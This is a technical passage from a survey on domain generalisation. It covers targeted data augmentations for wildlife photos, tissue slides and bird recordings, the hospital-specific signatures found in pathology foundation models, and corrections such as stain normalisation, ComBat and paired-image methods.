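The threshold at p_dom resembles the one for IRM, but it concerns the average error on new environments from the same population, not the error under the most harmful change in the spurious features.

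### Three targeted augmentations

**Wildlife photographs.** The training set of iWildCam has about 130,000 photographs from 243 fixed cameras, and the task is to name the species. The augmentation works as follows:

1. One network finds the animal in the photograph and a second traces its outline.
2. The program cuts out the animal along the outline.
3. It picks a random photograph with no animal in it, from a training camera that has also recorded this species.
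4. It pastes the animal onto that photograph and keeps the original label.

More than a third of the training photographs are empty, so there are plenty of backgrounds. Step 3 makes the augmentation targeted, because the low-level scenery changes but the animal usually stays in a habitat where it lives.

In Camelyon17, a network trained on tissue-slide patches from three hospitals classifies whether a small patch contains a tumour. Laboratories dye the tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink, but the exact colours vary between laboratories. In 2018, Tellez and colleagues devised an augmentation that randomises these colours. It takes the logarithm of each pixel's brightness, which indicates how much dye the light passed through, and uses a fixed matrix to separate the dyes. It then multiplies the amount of each dye by a random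 factor within 5% or 10% of 1, adds a small random offset and converts the result back into an image. The cells keep their shapes and positions. Every pixel changes, but at most six numbers control the change, a factor and an offset for each of three dye channels.

Gao and colleagues assembled BirdCalls from 4,897 five-second recordings made by 12 microphones, nine of which supply the training data. The network identifies one of 31 species, or no bird, from a spectrogram, an image of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Experts had already drawn boxes around the calls. The augmentation copies the contents of a box onto a birdless recording from the same region (the Amazon Basin, Hawaii or the north-eastern United States). It then randomly varies the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

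### Results at new sites

The scores below are for cameras, hospitals and microphones that were not in the training data. They are accuracies for Camelyon17 and F1 scores averaged over the classes for the other two datasets. LISA blends images of the same class from different environments, and the adversarial method penalises features that reveal the environment.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
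|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| LISA | 29.6 | 73.6 | 29.4 |
| IRM | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| CORAL | 30.3 | 62.3 | 27.7 |
| Adversarial | 28.6 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best alternative by 3.2 to 15.2 points. IRM, CORAL and the adversarial method never beat ERM by more than half a point, in line with the earlier benchmark results. The comparison is uneven because the invariance methods received only the name of each image's source, while the augmentations used outlines, boxes and a person's knowledge of the nuisance. In practice, this kind of knowledge helped far more than an invariance penalty.

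The improvement is clearest on Camelyon17, where stain jitter raised accuracy from 89.3% to 96.7% in the training hospitals and from 65.2% to 90.5% in the new one, reducing the gap between them from 24 points to six. Gao and colleagues also show that a threshold on average colour partly separates tumour from healthy tissue within the training hospitals, so a model could use colour as a simple shortcut.

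On iWildCam, the score on familiar cameras also rose, from 46.5 to 50.2, so some of the gain on new cameras was general improvement. Scores on familiar and new cameras usually rise together along a straight line. The pasted images raised the score on new cameras above that line, while generic augmentations only moved scores along it.

Results on BirdCalls could still improve a lot. Gao and colleagues trained a network on 365 recordings from the three test microphones, and it scored 51.9 on other recordings from the same microphones. This test set was smaller, so the score isn't strictly comparable with the 37.8 in the table.

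Augmentation helps a large pre-trained network less. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on a vast set of captioned images, ordinary training reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 and stain jitter raised this to 97.1%. On iWildCam, augmentation raised the score from 43.5 to 45.5. On both datasets, switching from the small network to CLIP improved the score more than adding augmentation to the small network did.

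### Keeping the habitat

Many invariance methods try to remove everything that identifies the source. In the linear analysis, an augmentation that randomises all the environment-dependent features has an excess error of K, however many environments are collected. This error is higher than the lower bound for ERM, but the augmentation beat ERM in simulations with little data and few environments.

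Many animals in wildlife camera photographs are blurred, distant or half hidden, so the animal's appearance alone may not be enough to identify the species. The habitat narrows the possibilities, since a camera in a Guatemalan forest will not photograph a wild African elephant.

Gao and colleagues tested how much habitat matters by pasting animals onto empty photographs from any training camera. The score on new cameras was 34.7, compared with 36.5 when they used only backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the species, and 30.2 for ERM. So most of the improvement came from breaking the link with particular cameras, and the rest from keeping the habitat. Pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country scored 36.7, which supports the idea that restricting backgrounds by species preserves geography.

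Habitat mattered more for bird calls. Mixing recordings only within a region gave 37.8, compared with 33.7 for mixing across all regions. Bird species hardly overlap between the three regions, so the insects in the background are a good clue to which birds are likely.

Cancer stage, which affects how tumours look, is a less obvious example in the tissue slides. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had earlier-stage cancer, but nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. Making features indistinguishable between hospitals would discard some of the evidence in the tumours' appearance, whereas stain jitter preserves it.

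Whether to keep such a feature depends on where the model will be used. A classifier that relies on habitat will probably do worse on an escaped animal or a species that has spread to a new continent. Gao and colleagues consider such changes unlikely for wildlife cameras, and their results show that guarding against them reduces performance at ordinary new sites.

### Changing the nuisance and nothing else

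An augmentation works when it has the same effect as changing the nuisance in the world and taking the picture again. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, state this as an equation. Let an image be x = f(h_d, h_y), where h_d are the features caused by the environment and h_y are those caused by the label. The augmentation must satisfy

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y),

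where do(h_d) means setting h_d to a new random value. The left side edits a finished image, and the right side is a new image of the same animal somewhere else.

The equation can fail because the edit also alters h_y, as when blending two tissue patches distorts the cells, or because it alters only part of h_d. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that one usually can't check for either problem, but argue that an imperfect augmentation still helps if it removes more of the spurious correlation than of the real evidence.

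Randomising only some of the spurious attributes can leave most of the excess error in place. In the linear model with five useful attributes, 500 spurious attributes and 20 environments, ERM has an excess error of at least 96% of K. If an augmentation randomises 450 of the spurious attributes, 55 attributes remain in total and the excess error is still at least 64% of K (author's calculation). This lower bound disappears only when fewer than 20 attributes remain.

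On BirdCalls, a real-world dataset, varying the spectrogram's colours without replacing the background scored 26.1, slightly below ERM. Microphone settings were evidently not the main way the new sites differed.

The range of the changes matters too. In a linear model, randomising a feature removes it completely, but a neural network may only learn to ignore a stain colour within the range it has seen. It could still make errors on much paler slides from another laboratory.

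Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations without expert knowledge. They train a classifier to identify the environment after each of ten common image changes, such as rotation and shifts in hue. They keep the change that makes the environment hardest to identify, plus any that are statistically tied with it. They report that this beat other methods on three benchmarks. But the rule cannot distinguish habitat from scenery, since both reveal the camera, so it would favour an augmentation that destroys both.

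### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Most research on tissue slides now starts from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of slides without diagnostic labels. The model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a small classifier makes a diagnosis from these numbers. Recent tests show that foundation models usually don't ignore staining, even when they are trained on slides from many laboratories.

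*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on the models' representations identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 69% to 83%, partly because some patches don't contain enough information to identify the cancer.

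Galstyan and colleagues showed with a linear classifier on Camelyon17 that being able to identify the centre does no harm in itself. The harm depends on how far the centre dominates the representations. For each patch, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 patches with the most similar representations. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Newer models were not always better, since Phikon scored 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

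The centre also affected the errors. When a classifier based on similar patches chose the wrong cancer type, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, the closest one came from the same centre as the misclassified patch more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

A linear classifier could in principle ignore the centre, but de Jong and colleagues found that it tended to fail on the same patches as the neighbour-based classifier. This evidence is weaker, because both classifiers would also fail on patches that are hard to read.

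Later studies still find the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that Kömen and colleagues analysed 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index whose maximum is 1. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) introduces another measure and finds that it ranks 20 models in nearly the same order on different datasets, with a correlation of about 0.90. Sensitivity to the hospital therefore seems to depend largely on the model.

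### The effect on diagnosis

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether these signatures affect the diagnosis of whole slides. They used six foundation models and four two-class tasks on skin, breast and lung tissue, with slides from two hospitals in each task. They varied the association between hospital and diagnosis in the training slides while keeping the number of slides fixed. They measured this association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible), and kept V at 0 in the test slides.

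Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes, fell as V rose, in most cases substantially. CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on text as well as images, held up well on one of the breast cancer tasks even at high V.

The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the whole range of V and over the four tasks. A slide contains many patches, so a further network has to combine them. Carretero and colleagues tried two such networks. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the patches, and TransMIL also lets the patches influence one another. ComBat is a statistical correction, explained below.

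| Foundation model | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| KEEP | 76.5% | 74.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Virchow2 | 72.2% | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| UNI2 | 71.9% | 70.7% | 70.3% | 69.8% |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| KAIKO | 67.3% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 66.0% |

A model can have a bad average because it relies on the hospital or because it is poor at the task even when V is 0. CONCH and KEEP, whose representations were least dominated by the hospital, have the best averages, and KAIKO, whose representations were the most dominated, has the worst. But on the skin slides, KEEP ranked fifth of the six models with ABMIL and first with TransMIL, so a test of the representation alone doesn't reliably predict how much the final diagnosis will suffer.

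### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain jitter varies the colours of slides, while stain normalisation gives every slide the same colours. Reinhard normalisation adjusts the mean and spread of each colour channel to match a reference image. Macenko normalisation estimates the colours of the individual dyes, then matches those to the reference.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tests Reinhard normalisation with several foundation models on CAMELYON16, an earlier set of slides. Reinhard normalisation protected the models less well than Macenko normalisation. When site and label matched completely in training, several models had an AUC close to zero, far worse than guessing, presumably because the test reversed the link between site and label. The paper attributes the failure to colour differences that Reinhard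 normalisation leaves behind.

Matching colour means and spreads adjusts only a few numbers per image. Scanners and laboratories can also differ in sharpness, fine-scale contrast and tissue thickness, and no colour adjustment removes these differences.

Batch correction changes the representation instead of the image. ComBat, developed for gene-expression data in 2007, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches every feature, then reverses those changes while trying to preserve biological differences. Carretero and colleagues tested it on 48 combinations of model, combining network and task. It lowered the score in 34 of them, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It often raised the score on CAMELYON16, by up to 7.8 points, but nearly always lowered it on one of the breast cancer tasks, by up to 8.5 points.

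Such corrections are risky when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a feature averages +1 for cancer and −1 for healthy tissue at both of two equally large hospitals, so there is no hospital effect to correct. If 90% of the slides at one hospital show cancer and 10% at the other, the hospital averages are 0.8 and −0.8. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides shrinks the difference between cancer and healthy tissue from 2 to 0.72 (author's calculation). ComBat can avoid this by taking the diagnosis into account, but not when every cancer slide comes from one hospital, because it then can't separate the effects of hospital and diagnosis.

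De Jong and colleagues make a related argument against removing information about the hospital afterwards. The directions that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode biology, partly because hospitals treat different patients. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction and still found drops in performance between centres.

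### Pairs that differ only in the nuisance

Scanning the same slide on two machines produces two images of the same tissue with different scanner signatures. Comparing them shows what the scanner changes, even if nobody can describe the change or write a program that imitates it.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) proposes training a network to give the same representation to images of the same object from different environments. It proves that the best representation for new environments is among those that agree on all such pairs. As with IRM's constraint, agreement alone is not enough, so the network must also learn to predict the label. Ilse and colleagues point out that real datasets rarely record which images show the same object, and none of their three benchmarks did. CoRe, another method that relies on such groups, can use an image and its augmented copy instead,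 but researchers must then again know how to alter the nuisance.

There seems to be little theory on how many pairs one needs, but the linear model of Wang and colleagues, x = Az_c + Bz_e, gives a rough answer. Subtracting one image of a pair from the other cancels the invariant part and leaves B(z_e − z_e′), a single spurious direction. Exposing all d_s spurious dimensions therefore takes at least d_s pairs, and d_s are enough if their differences are linearly independent (author's calculation). This is more than the order log d_s environments that Chen and colleagues need under their assumptions, but pairs are usually much easier to obtain than environments and need no diagnostic labels.

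As with environments, the variety of pairs matters more than their number. If the second scanner shifts every image in the same way, a thousand rescanned slides reveal only one nuisance direction. Real pairs are also imperfect, since two scans may be slightly misaligned and two differently stained slices contain different cells.

Researchers working on text have tried the reverse kind of pair, in which people edit a passage just enough to change its label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses such edits in a linear model with invariant and spurious features. These pairs reveal only the label-carrying features that the editors happened to change, just as pairs that alter the nuisance reveal only the spurious features that vary within them.

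Recent work on pathology models applies a similar idea through contrastive fine-tuning, which pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes the others apart. The main test is PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised every model's average robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing most close to 0.9. The representations separated the biological classes almost as well as before.

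That is a better record than ComBat's, although the two studies measured different things. The index describes which patches a model treats as similar, and KEEP's results show that a good score on such a measure does not guarantee reliable diagnoses. The paper also tests whether a model can match images of the same tissue across scanners and stains. The scanners and stains were new to the model but the tissue was not, so the test does not show how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tissue.
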